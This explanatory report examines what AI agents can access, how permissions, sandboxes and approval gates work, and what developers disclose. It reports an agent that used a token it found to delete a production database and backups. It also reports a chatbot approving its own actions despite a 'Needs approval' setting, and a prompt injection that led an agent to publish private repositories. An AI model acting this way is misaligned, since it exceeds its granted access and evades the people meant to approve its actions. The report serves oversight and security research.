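# Reporting requirements and transparency gaps for AI agent permissions

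## What is an AI agent's permission, and who can see it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools that change something outside the conversation. For example, a system that drafts an email, looks up the recipient and sends it is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts the email is not. Agents repair software, book travel, update sales records and answer customers, and each of these jobs requires access to someone's files, accounts or money. A permission is a rule or credential that grants this access by letting an agent read, write, spend, run code or communicate in a given system. No public body keeps a systematic record of the permissions that agents hold. Instead, there is a patchwork of company disclosures, identity schemes, registries, laws on advanced AI and incident reports.

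The word "agent" has no agreed definition. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what developers publish about 30 products, counts only systems that work with little oversight, pursue complex goals, act directly on their environment and handle varied tasks. The Index therefore excludes coding-only assistants such as GitHub Copilot, which Anthropic's definition would probably include. Any reporting requirement also has to define "agent", and a narrow definition exempts systems that hold real credentials.

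### How an agent comes to hold access

An agent is built around a language model, which on its own only produces output. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as usually also having a system prompt that defines its job, a memory and a set of tools. The model requests a tool, and the tool carries out the action on the machine, according to the University of Vermont's help page *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*. For example, one tool reads a file and another runs a command. A connector links the agent to another company's service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for finding and calling tools.

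The service an agent connects to will require a credential, such as a password or a token (a string of characters that stands in for a login). Many tokens have scopes, which specify the kinds of operation the holder may perform. The basic distinction is between the right to read and the right to write, which means to change, send or delete.

Two more controls limit what happens after that, and OpenAI's documentation for Codex, its coding agent, clearly distinguishes them. A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files the agent's commands can change and whether they can reach the network. The approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask for approval. An approval gate, in the strict sense, is a point where a person must confirm an action before the agent takes it.

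When an employee opens a terminal in a project folder and starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it runs under the employee's account rather than one of its own. In recent versions, terminal sessions start by default in auto mode, in which, according to Anthropic, a second model reviews actions instead of the user. In this mode, the agent can also read files outside the project folder without asking. In Manual mode, formerly the usual starting point, the agent starts with read-only access, asks before it edits files or runs most commands, and can write only inside the folder where it started. The sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Even then, Anthropic says, it covers only shell commands, and connectors that run on the employee's machine keep the employee's full access. Codex starts with a sandbox on and the network off, so the two products do much the same work but start with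 quite different access.

Now the employee connects the agent to GitHub, the service where the company stores its code, and asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) works through this case. The task needs two read-only tools. If the employee logs in with an older type of token that carries the broad "repo" scope, the agent gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the employee can open, and 16 of those tools can write.

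### Granted, effective and exercised access

Granted access is what someone deliberately allowed the agent to do. Here it includes the project folder and the 40 GitHub tools, because the employee chose that token, even if they had only two of the tools in mind.

Effective access is everything the agent could reach with its credentials and network connections. Parkinson and colleagues define a nearly identical notion, "effective authority", as the set of operations the agent can carry out on specific resources at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server within reach. The employee's agent has no sandbox, so its effective access includes other folders on the computer, any keys stored in them, and whatever those keys open.

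Exercised access is the part the agent has actually used, as shown in logs: in this case a few read requests to one repository.

Exercised access always falls within effective access, since an agent cannot use what it cannot reach. Granted access can differ from both. A rule may allow an action that an expired token blocks, and a forgotten key may open a system that nobody meant the agent to use. The second happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent from Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system kept for testing. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the agent hit a credential mismatch, searched the code, found a token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the production database and its backups. The agent had been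 given work in staging, but its effective access included production because it could read the token. A list of the access PocketOS meant to grant, made the day before, would probably not have shown this risk.

Anthropic's security page states that "Claude Code only has the permissions you grant it," which is true only if a grant includes everything the user's account can open. OpenAI's *Sandbox security*, a guide for software developers, states more precisely that code generated by an agent can use the files, credentials and network available to its environment.

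The gap between the three has ordinary causes. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), agents are useful because they are flexible, which tempts developers to expose broad sets of tools and credentials at the start. Most of this access then goes unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which identities across several cloud services used 1% of their permissions, though this figure covers cloud accounts in general and is only a rough guide to agents. Unused access still matters because a hostile instruction can exploit it. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a report that text planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing them. Logs of the access an agent used don't show what its task required, either. In a test of 11 agents over 544 scenarios, also cited by Parkinson and colleagues,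 six picked a more powerful tool than they needed more than 30% of the time.

An agent can also have effective access through other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it, or can influence a second agent that holds the data. A reviewer who checks each permission separately will approve them all and miss the access they give in combination.

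### Why phone-style permissions fit badly

Phone apps declare which features and data they want, and the user agrees either when installing the app or when it first asks for, say, the phone's location. Wu and colleagues argue that both methods rely on assumptions that don't hold for agents. Consent at installation requires knowing beforehand what the app will need, but an agent told to book a flight works out along the way that it needs a travel site, a date of birth and a credit card. A faulty or malicious booking tool may also ask for a passport number, even for a domestic trip. Consent on request works when the requests are few, but an agent may need a dozen pieces of information for one errand, and approving each of them could take the user as much effort as booking the flight.

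People who face many permission prompts tend to approve them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, cite earlier research in which overwhelmed users granted more than they should have, and Parkinson and colleagues report one vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts. Those users may have been careless, or most of the requests may have deserved approval. An outsider who knows that an agent asks for approval therefore still knows little about how closely anyone checks its requests.

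Some researchers would keep the phone model and improve it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) proposes that each skill, an add-on for one type of task, declare its permissions and that the agent software enforce them at every call. A weather skill, for example, should not have access to private email. Wu and colleagues also allow that advance consent could suit the step where a user links an account. The proposal is sound for individual skills, which have fixed purposes, but less useful for an agent that chooses among weather, email and payment skills as it goes. The declarations would also have to be far more detailed than current ones. A declaration such as "can send email" limits only which tools an agent sees. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* distinguishes this from limits on whether the current step calls for a tool, on the recipient or amount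 in a given call, on how much data comes back, and on what a sub-agent inherits.

Others want permissions to change with the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises agent developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity. Parkinson and colleagues propose granting extra authority for short periods, within limits the owner sets in advance. Wu and colleagues trained a model to predict users' decisions, using 205 participants' answers about imagined situations. Its predictions matched the participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, so about one in seven was wrong. These ideas may well make agents safer, but they complicate reporting. If permissions change with every task, a list made at installation is immediately out of date, and a useful record would have to include both the owner's limits and the access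 held on a given day.

### The chain of parties

An AI agent in use involves five parties. The developer trains the model, the agent builder turns it into a product, the deployer runs the product and grants it access, the user gives it tasks, and an outside service receives its actions. One company can fill several of these roles. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar division in the EU's AI Act between model providers, system providers, and deployers, which does not include the outside service. According to *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026), each party generally sees only what it directly manages.

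| Party | What it can usually see | What it cannot see alone |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Calls to its model and the customer account behind them | The agent's surroundings, and what its actions did outside |
| Agent builder | The product's design, tools and default settings | Each customer's credentials and circumstances; the inside of a bought-in model |
| Deployer | The accounts it issued, its settings, and logs if it keeps them | How the model works; changes inside other companies' tools |
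| User | Requests, prompts for approval and results | Everything the credentials open; some automatic approvals |
| Outside service | The account or token used and the actions taken | Which agent is calling, on which model, and who runs it |

Anthropic's study of its own traffic shows that how much a developer can see depends on its role. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, an agent it builds itself. When customers built their own agents on its models, it saw only individual tool calls, which it could not reliably join into sessions, and it could not determine whether the financial trades its model ordered went through. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, whose business customers configure agents on OpenAI's models without being able to inspect those models, while the platform cannot foresee every use.

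The deployer can best see what an agent has access to, if it collects the records. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes logs of user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections, and notes that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, not why. But even a careful deployer depends on others. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a tool's definition can turn malicious after someone has trusted it, and Anthropic does not security-audit the connectors in its own directory. Users also see less of what an agent does than the interface suggests. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, a setting labelled "Needs approval" sometimes let the Claude chatbot approve an action itself without notifying the user.

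The outside service is often the first to notice harm, but it is the least able to trace the source. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in one of its own evaluations, but the source became clear only when the two investigations were brought together. OpenAI controlled both the model and the test, yet even this short chain of control did not make the source easier to identify. Chocron and colleagues concede that human attackers are also hard to trace and that investigators can solve single cases by hand. They worry about volume, since agents act quickly and in large numbers.

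### Four kinds of report

Outsiders have practical reasons to want more information than this. A service must decide whether to give an agent access, and after an accident someone has to find out who can stop the agent. Regulators cannot judge whether safeguards are adequate without knowing what agents can access.

An access inventory lists the agents an organisation runs on a given date, the credentials they hold, the systems those credentials open and where the agents need a person's approval. It shows what agents can access only if it covers everything they can actually reach, including access the organisation didn't intend to grant. At PocketOS, an inventory of intended grants would have missed the token.

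When an agent contacts a service, proof of identity shows which agent it is, who runs it and for whom it acts. Staufer and colleagues observe that verifying an agent's identity or proving what it did is much harder without signed requests. But proof of identity doesn't show which other systems the agent can enter. If the Cursor agent had proved its identity, the company hosting PocketOS's data would have known who was deleting the data, but the token would still have allowed the deletion.

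An incident account covers one event and may not describe the access involved. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, opens with a summary that names the model and the product, mentions a 30-hour outage and attributes the deletion to a misread task. The stray token, the detail another company would most want to know, appears instead in the news report held by the AI Incident Database. Incident accounts also cover only the access that went wrong, and their number is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents could have done the same thing.

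A risk assessment is a judgement about what could go wrong and whether the safeguards are good enough. Before release, a developer can test whether its model tends to use credentials it finds, but it cannot know whether a customer will leave a key to the production database in a file the agent can read. Its assessment of the model therefore relies on assumptions about access that only the deployer can check.

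## What do developers publish about their agents' access?

The deployer has the best records of an agent's access, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders can read what companies publish about their products: help pages, security pages, terms of use and system cards, which are developers' reports on a release and its safety tests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt to gather this material. It records 45 types of information about each of 30 products, based on what was public as of 31 December 2025.

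### How the researchers built the Index

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), the first edition, covered 67 systems. For the second, Staufer and colleagues chose fewer products and examined each more closely. They rewrote most of the questions and kept only nine fields unchanged, so comparing the two editions reveals little about whether disclosure has improved.

The team used language models to search the web and found 95 candidate products. To stay on the list, a product had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to write to a computer as well as read from it. It also needed some sign of influence, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work. The 30 that passed are 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

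These rules leave out some agents that are important to questions of access. Cursor, whose agent deleted PocketOS's data, was one of the 95 candidates but is not among the 30 products on the AI Agent Index website, presumably because it is mainly a coding tool. The Index also excludes systems that companies keep for internal use, and the Hugging Face intrusion came from one of OpenAI's own evaluations. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that internal systems are much more opaque than the ones they studied.

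Seven of the researchers filled in the entries. Each took a set of fields across all the products, which helped keep the answers consistent, and at least one colleague reviewed every answer. They resolved 37 disagreements through discussion, then used a language model with web search to look for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. Where possible, they opened accounts and tried demonstrations to see the interface. They did not test how the agents behaved, so an entry records what a company has published about a control, not whether the control works.

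In December 2025 the team sent every company its draft entry and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% responded, and companies commented in substance on just four of the 30 products, so most entries rest on the researchers' reading alone. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems* gives a response rate of 36% for the first edition. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to their new selection rules, which removed many academic projects whose creators had replied readily. That seems plausible, but it also means the companies with the most widely used agents were the least forthcoming.

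### Which controls companies document

No field in the Index records which credentials an agent holds, what scopes they have or how long they last. The closest is "action space", where the researchers noted which tools can write and whether the agent can act without approval. Entries with any content average 14 words. Claude Code's entry lists the file system, bash commands (instructions typed to the computer) and MCP. This is accurate, but it applies equally to an agent confined to one project folder and an agent connected to a company's payroll. Twenty of the 30 products support MCP, so what they can reach depends partly on which outside tools someone attaches.

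Several other fields cover the controls around an agent's access:

| Control | What Staufer and colleagues found | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools | 8 of 30 products, all aimed at consumers, restrict what their tools may do | Which accounts a particular user has connected |
| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 of 30 document one, mainly coding tools and browser agents | Whether it is on in a given installation |
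| Approval gates | 3 command-line agents ask before sensitive steps such as file edits; 4 browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as payments | Whether users have switched the gates off |
| Stop controls | 20 of 30 document a way to pause or stop; 4 others act autonomously with none documented | Whether a stop also cancels actions already under way elsewhere |
| Action traces | 10 of 30 show detailed traces; 6 show only summarised reasoning | Whether anyone keeps or reads them |
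| Usage monitoring | 12 of 30 offer users none, or only a notice at the usage limit | What the company monitors for itself |

The approval figures cover two kinds of product, so their sum is not the total number of products that ask for approval. HubSpot's agents, for example, ask for approval by default but belong to neither group. The figures therefore don't show that the other 23 products act without approval.

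The "usage monitoring" field is also narrower than it sounds. It covers what users can see about their own activity, and much of that has nothing to do with access. In the AI Agent Index, Claude Code's entry lists a display of how much of the model's working memory the user has filled. For ChatGPT, the researchers found only a message that appears when the user reaches a limit. A company could score well on this field without showing anyone which files or accounts its agent had opened.

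Developers document few safeguards for some of the products that act most independently. Staufer and colleagues rate autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Browser agents operate at levels 4 and 5. On the business platforms, people design agents at levels 1 and 2, but the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5. On six of these platforms, an event such as an incoming email can start an agent that completes its task with nobody involved. Yet for seven of the 13 business platforms, developers describe optional guardrails and no sandbox. Three business platforms, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n, are among the four products without a documented stop control.

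### Safety tests and system cards

Companies explain how their products work far more readily than how they tested them. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 entries, which cover 45 fields for each of 30 products. Eight of the fields concern safety. Of their 240 entries, 135 had no public information, so safety accounts for about three-fifths of the gaps but less than a fifth of the fields.

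The gaps are largest for business platforms (66% of safety entries), followed by browser agents (60%) and chat products (44%). The order of the first two deserves little weight because the later version of the paper reversed it. In February 2026, University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reported gaps of 64% for browser agents and 63% for business platforms, with 198 empty entries in total. Chat products have clearly fewer gaps in both versions.

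Few companies report tests of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent for only four of the 13 products with frontier levels of autonomy. The four are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, and Staufer and colleagues credit each with an agent-specific system card. This count is generous, because Claude Code's entry cites the system card for a model, Claude Opus 4.5, though that card has a section on misuse of agents. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers count only two dedicated agent cards, for ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

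A model card can show how often the model follows a malicious instruction hidden in a web page, but not what an attacker could reach when it does. Staufer told the university that many developers disclose information about the language model but little or nothing about the agents built on it, although planning, tools and memory also shape an agent's behaviour.

Tests by outsiders are rarer still. Staufer and colleagues found them for three products and no information for 23. SecureBio tested ChatGPT Agent for biological risks. Claude Code's entry cites a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, on attacks against agents that use tools. A simple count of outside tests would treat these two alike, although the Gray Swan test bears directly on what an agent might do with its access and the SecureBio test is mainly about dangerous knowledge.

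### ChatGPT Agent and HubSpot Breeze

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 to carry out tasks on websites for users. OpenAI trained the model, built the product and runs the agent's virtual computer, so it is about as well placed as any company to describe the agent's access. Its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, lists a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access for running code, and connectors to outside applications such as Google Drive. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry adds that users must provide input for some tasks, such as checking out a shopping cart, must watch the agent during sensitive ones, and can stop it at any time. The agent also signs its web requests so that sites can verify where they came from.

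This list usefully shows the kinds of access the product supports, but actual access differs from user to user. One person may ask the agent to compare train times on public websites, while another logs it into a bank and connects a work drive. Even if OpenAI fully described the connectors and the virtual computer, readers would not know what any one user's agent can open. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page with the same title as the card, advises users to enable only the apps a task needs, avoid sensitive logins and clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions.

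The gap is much wider for HubSpot, which sells software that businesses use to keep customer records and run their marketing and sales. Its Breeze platform lets a customer's staff assemble agents from ready-made parts. According to HubSpot's guide *Use tools in Breeze studio*, last updated in July 2026, an administrator first allows AI features to use customer records, files and other data. An employee then picks tools for the agent that fetch data, generate text, or take action by changing records, publishing content or triggering other changes. A tool that takes action needs a person's approval by default, but the employee can switch this off. A HubSpot page for developers states that an agent has no access to customer records unless someone gives it a tool to fetch them.

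Two customers can therefore end up with very different agents from the same product. One agent might read sales records and write a summary each morning, while the other might update those records and publish web pages without review. HubSpot could accurately say that Breeze asks for approval by default, but that would not be true of the second agent.

HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* includes a model card for each ready-made agent, describing what the agent does and naming the security frameworks that apply. The Data Agent's card, for instance, lists the kinds of data the agent may use (a customer's records, calls, emails and documents, as well as the web), but not which of them a given customer has turned on. Staufer and colleagues report that an outside firm tested Breeze's security by trying to break in, and that HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

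Staufer and colleagues argue that Breeze's focus on a customer's internal databases works as a natural sandbox, because it limits what an agent can affect outside the company. This holds for the agent that writes morning summaries. But HubSpot's guide also covers tools from other companies and mentions a way to connect external ones. HubSpot's own tools can also publish content, so how much an agent can affect outside the company depends on which tools the customer chooses.

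OpenAI also offers a platform of this kind, Agent Builder. According to its entry in the AI Agent Index, customers choose whether to add an approval gate and specify what data the agent can read. OpenAI's guidance recommends keeping approvals on. Six of the entry's eight safety fields contain "None found", though OpenAI published detailed tests of ChatGPT Agent. This must be partly because a builder platform has no single finished agent to test, but that doesn't fully excuse the gap, since OpenAI could test a few typical agents and publish the results.

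A company that runs an agent platform could also report more about access than it does. It knows which tools it offers, which safeguards are on by default and which of those a customer can remove. It may also be able to count what customers choose. HubSpot's interface shows a customer which agents have used a tool in the past 30 days, so the company presumably has the data to work out how widely each tool is used. It is less clear whether HubSpot also records how many customers have switched off approval. Even complete records would cover only HubSpot's own system. If a tool connects to another company's service, the agent's access there depends on the account that the customer used.

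Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Their evidence supports this well for safety tests, since developers and agent builders know which tests they have run and most publish no results. For access, the case studies suggest that requiring developers and builders to report would mainly produce a list of possible connections, and only the deployer could say which of them exist.

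### Whether silence means absence

The Index uses "None" when the researchers confirmed that a product lacks something, and "None found" when they found no public information about it. Most of the gaps in the Index are marked "None found", so news reports that present them as missing safeguards go further than the evidence allows.

In the Agent Builder entry, for example, the field for bug bounties, which are payments to people who report security flaws, contains "None found". Yet the Index's entry for ChatGPT Agent mentions that OpenAI has a general bug bounty, which may well cover Agent Builder too. The annotators were looking for facts about the specific product, so they could miss a company-wide safeguard. Language is another source of gaps. Only one of the five Chinese companies' products came with a published safety framework. Native speakers checked the material in Mandarin, but Staufer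 and colleagues caution that the companies may not document their compliance in public. They also acknowledge that they may have missed internal evaluations.

Still, when a company publishes nothing on a subject, that is some evidence that it has nothing good to report. Developers published capability test results for nine of the 30 products, often without any safety results. A company with good safety results has a commercial reason to publish them, particularly if it sells to businesses, and every company here had four weeks to point out what the researchers had missed. The inference is stronger for tests than for product features, because a stop button may exist without a help page to describe it, and anyone with an account could quickly check.

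Complete documentation can still be out of date. Staufer and colleagues found information on all eight safety fields only for Claude Code. Its entry describes Manual mode, in which the user confirms edits and commands, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for terminal sessions. Anyone who relied on the entry in late 2026 would be wrong about the product's most important approval gate. The AI Agent Index website still presented the 2025 edition in August 2026. The researchers accept corrections at any time, but a yearly survey cannot keep up with settings that a company can change in a software update.

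For builder platforms, the entries describe the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. This is a sensible way to judge risk, but it probably overstates what most customers' agents can do.

### What users can see, edit and revoke

Staufer and colleagues recorded agents' controls without testing them, but Michael and Roesner tested the controls of five commercial agents in a 2026 trial: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork (a desktop agent that works with the user's files), ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, ChatGPT's agent mode, and Codex. They set up each agent in a clean environment and looked through its menus for permission settings. Where they could, they granted access to a Gmail account or a folder made for the experiment. They then asked for tasks such as drafting and sending an email, repeated them under every available setting, and withdrew the access to check whether the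 agent had lost it.

| Agent | What the user can control | What the user cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Whether each permission is always allowed, needs approval or is blocked | Automatic approvals under "Needs approval", short of removing the tool |
| Claude Cowork | Whether to grant access to files in a folder | Withdrawal of that access from within the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval of each action that falls under a permission | Approval in advance, or an end to the prompts |
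| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permission settings found | What the agent does in the remote browser |
| Codex | Whether a model reviews actions in the user's place (off by default) | Which tools that review applies to within a session |

The Claude chatbot could approve its own actions under the "Needs approval" setting, and this was easy to miss. In one test it created an email draft without asking, and Michael and Roesner noticed a tag in the browser's technical log that marked the request as needing no approval. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Neither the setting nor a description of it in a system card would have revealed this.

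A new Claude Cowork session starts without the permissions granted in earlier ones, but the earlier sessions stay in the app's history and keep their access if the user reopens them. An on-screen warning wrongly suggests that starting a new task removes the old permission. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users can permanently withdraw this access only through the operating system's own controls, if it has any, or by uninstalling the app. An inventory based on the current session would miss the access that earlier sessions still have.

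In *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT's agent mode would request permission before consequential actions. Michael and Roesner found no way to approve or deny the agent's actions, and it opened Gmail freely, although ChatGPT needed permission to do so in chat mode. These findings may be compatible with OpenAI's promise, since OpenAI may not consider opening an inbox consequential and the tests that Michael and Roesner describe involved email and files, not purchases. The agent may also have changed in the year between the announcement and the tests. But if the model decides when to ask, there is no rule that users can set beforehand or outsiders can inspect.

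These results come from five products made by two companies. Michael and Roesner warn that such products change quickly and may behave differently from one attempt to the next. They treated all five as closed source, so they could not see how the software stores a permission, but Staufer and colleagues list Codex's agent software as open, perhaps because they examined a different version. Even so, the tests are a strong argument against relying on documents alone, because a few weeks of ordinary use revealed faults that no survey of published material could have found.

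Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed systems for user permissions, 20 from research papers and one open-source program. They checked whether each system requires little work from the user (over half do), has rules with a formal basis (11 do) and has enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement (12 do). None meets all three criteria. The proposals lag behind the commercial products on revocation. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after setting it, and two of those allow changes only between sessions.

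Some of the proposals would nevertheless make access easier to report. Five of them predict what each task should allow instead of asking the user for settings. This may make access less transparent to the user, but all five write the prediction as structured rules, which software could save with the date and the task. A deployer that kept those rules would have a more detailed record of what it allowed its agent to do each time than any company in the Index publishes about its product.

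## What is known about the access agents hold in practice?

Product documents describe what an agent could connect to. Nobody has a list of agents and their credentials, so researchers have had to measure indirectly what access people actually grant. They have used developers' traffic, public tool catalogues, settings files and surveys, each of which captures a different part of an agent's access.

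### Anthropic's usage data

A developer receives every request that agents make to the models it hosts, so it has a wider view of real use than any outsider. In February 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026, sampled at random from the interface on which customers run their own agents. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the records, so Claude classified each call from its context. Claude estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement, that 73% had a human in the loop in some way, and that 0.8% of actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

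The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When Anthropic checked a sample by hand, Claude's classifications of no human involvement were nearly always right, but it sometimes identified involvement where there was none. However, some customers may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and the figure would miss those reviews.

More fundamentally, the study counts calls rather than agents, so a coding agent that makes 500 small edits has 500 times the weight of an agent that makes one bank transfer. An agent that holds the password to a production database but spends the day reading files adds only harmless calls to the total. The 0.8% therefore shows how rarely agents did something irreversible, but gives almost no information about how many agents had the access to do so.

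The same study covers Claude Code, where users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they watch the work instead of approving each step. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it was asking for missing credentials, tokens or access about 12% of the time. Access can therefore grow during a task, though the study doesn't record what the agent asked for or whether the user granted it.

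Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change and which commands to run. The agent took about ten actions per prompt on average. Someone who gives the agent access to a folder or a server therefore usually leaves it to decide how much of that access to use. The share of sessions spent operating software, including deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Such work often requires access to live systems, so the risks have probably risen too. The study leaves out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic acknowledges are a substantial share of activity.

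The closest thing to a count of granted access is in a product announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Another two figures show how broad these rules were: 5% allowed any command, and a further 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. It is unclear whether these two percentages are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost half had given the agent practically unlimited power to run code. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter had. The announcement also reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed and that users approved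 97% of the prompts they saw.

Anthropic published these numbers to argue for auto mode, so it had a reason to choose ones that make manual approval look weak. They are still valuable because they describe what users had set up, not what they remember setting up. But they need careful interpretation, because the same settings file can now grant different access depending on the mode. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, then restores it when the user switches to another mode.

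### Public tool listings

Outsiders can see which tools people publish for agents, though not a developer's traffic. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, draws on 177,436 tools collected from 19,388 public MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. The collection runs from November 2024 to February 2026.

Stein used a language model to sort the tools by their direct effect. A perception tool reads data, for example by searching for concert tickets. A reasoning tool analyses information. An action tool changes something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending cryptocurrency. Human validators agreed with 81% of the model's labels. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because developers adopted general tools for controlling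 a browser or a computer. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

A tool can be listed without being connected to any agent, and it gives an agent no access until someone supplies an account. What the agent can reach then depends on that account, so the same email tool could open an empty test inbox or a chief executive's correspondence.

Downloads are better evidence of interest, but they count installations, not use. A developer who sets up a fresh virtual machine each morning may download the same server every day, while someone who adds a ready-made connector to a chatbot may download nothing. Stein could match only 3,854 servers to download figures, and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has one tool that reads and nine that write, each installation adds nine to the action count, even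 if the agent only reads. Stein accepts that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The trend towards tools that act is large enough to hold despite these problems, and it is a useful early warning for a regulator (the Institute built the monitor with the Bank of England). However, the 65% figure does not measure the share of agents with write access.

The labels also depend on what a tool's publisher wrote about it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used a language model to compare the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93%. Most often the description overstated what the code could do, which would make an agent's access look larger than it was. Other tools changed files or settings, or sent data elsewhere, without disclosing it. The researchers illustrate the problem with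 a weather tool that would be classed as read-only from its description but also stores the city in a history and updates the user's profile.

MCP gives publishers a standard way to declare that a tool only reads, or that it may destroy something. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, checked these declarations on 98,291 tools from servers that were listed in the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and answered their queries. Publishers marked only 3.1% of the tools as possibly destructive. The rest are not necessarily harmless. For about a third, publishers left the field for destructive operations blank, and for more than half, they filled it in but also marked the tool as read-only, which makes the field meaningless. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every field on each. Nearly half of the other publishers' tools had no declarations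 of any kind.

### Default settings and shared configurations

Source code is more reliable evidence than labels. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined tools that can irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. From a sample of 1,000 repositories in the official registry, they estimate that 90% of such tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). The application that runs the agent could ask for approval instead, but 16 of the 25 open-source applications they examined have no approval step by default. They found that 60.7% of the possible pairs of tool and application would let a destructive call go ahead without a person's approval.

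This result isn't directly comparable to Anthropic's finding that a human was in the loop for 73% of calls, which seems to contradict it. Yao and colleagues counted combinations possible under default settings, rather than actual calls, and gave obscure and popular applications equal weight. When they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, the figure fell to 47.5%. A person can also be in the loop without approving each call. The study is good evidence that nobody can assume an approval gate exists, but it doesn't measure how often one is missing in practice.

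They also found that labelling a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 applications and developer kits they examined. Some of the 39 asked for approval with or without the label, and the rest ignored it. Better declarations would therefore help an outside observer count risky tools, but would not by themselves restrict any agent.

Some deployers publish their agents' settings along with their code. For *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned 2,660 agent setups in public GitHub repositories. They found broad permission to run commands in the settings of 67, which is 2.5% of all setups and 12.6% of the 533 with settings files or similar components. Another 3.8% of all setups included skills that approve a broad set of tools in advance.

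Even that is well below Anthropic's figures for individual users, probably because people keep their personal rules on their own machines and share only what a whole team needs. If so, public repositories greatly understate the access that agents hold.

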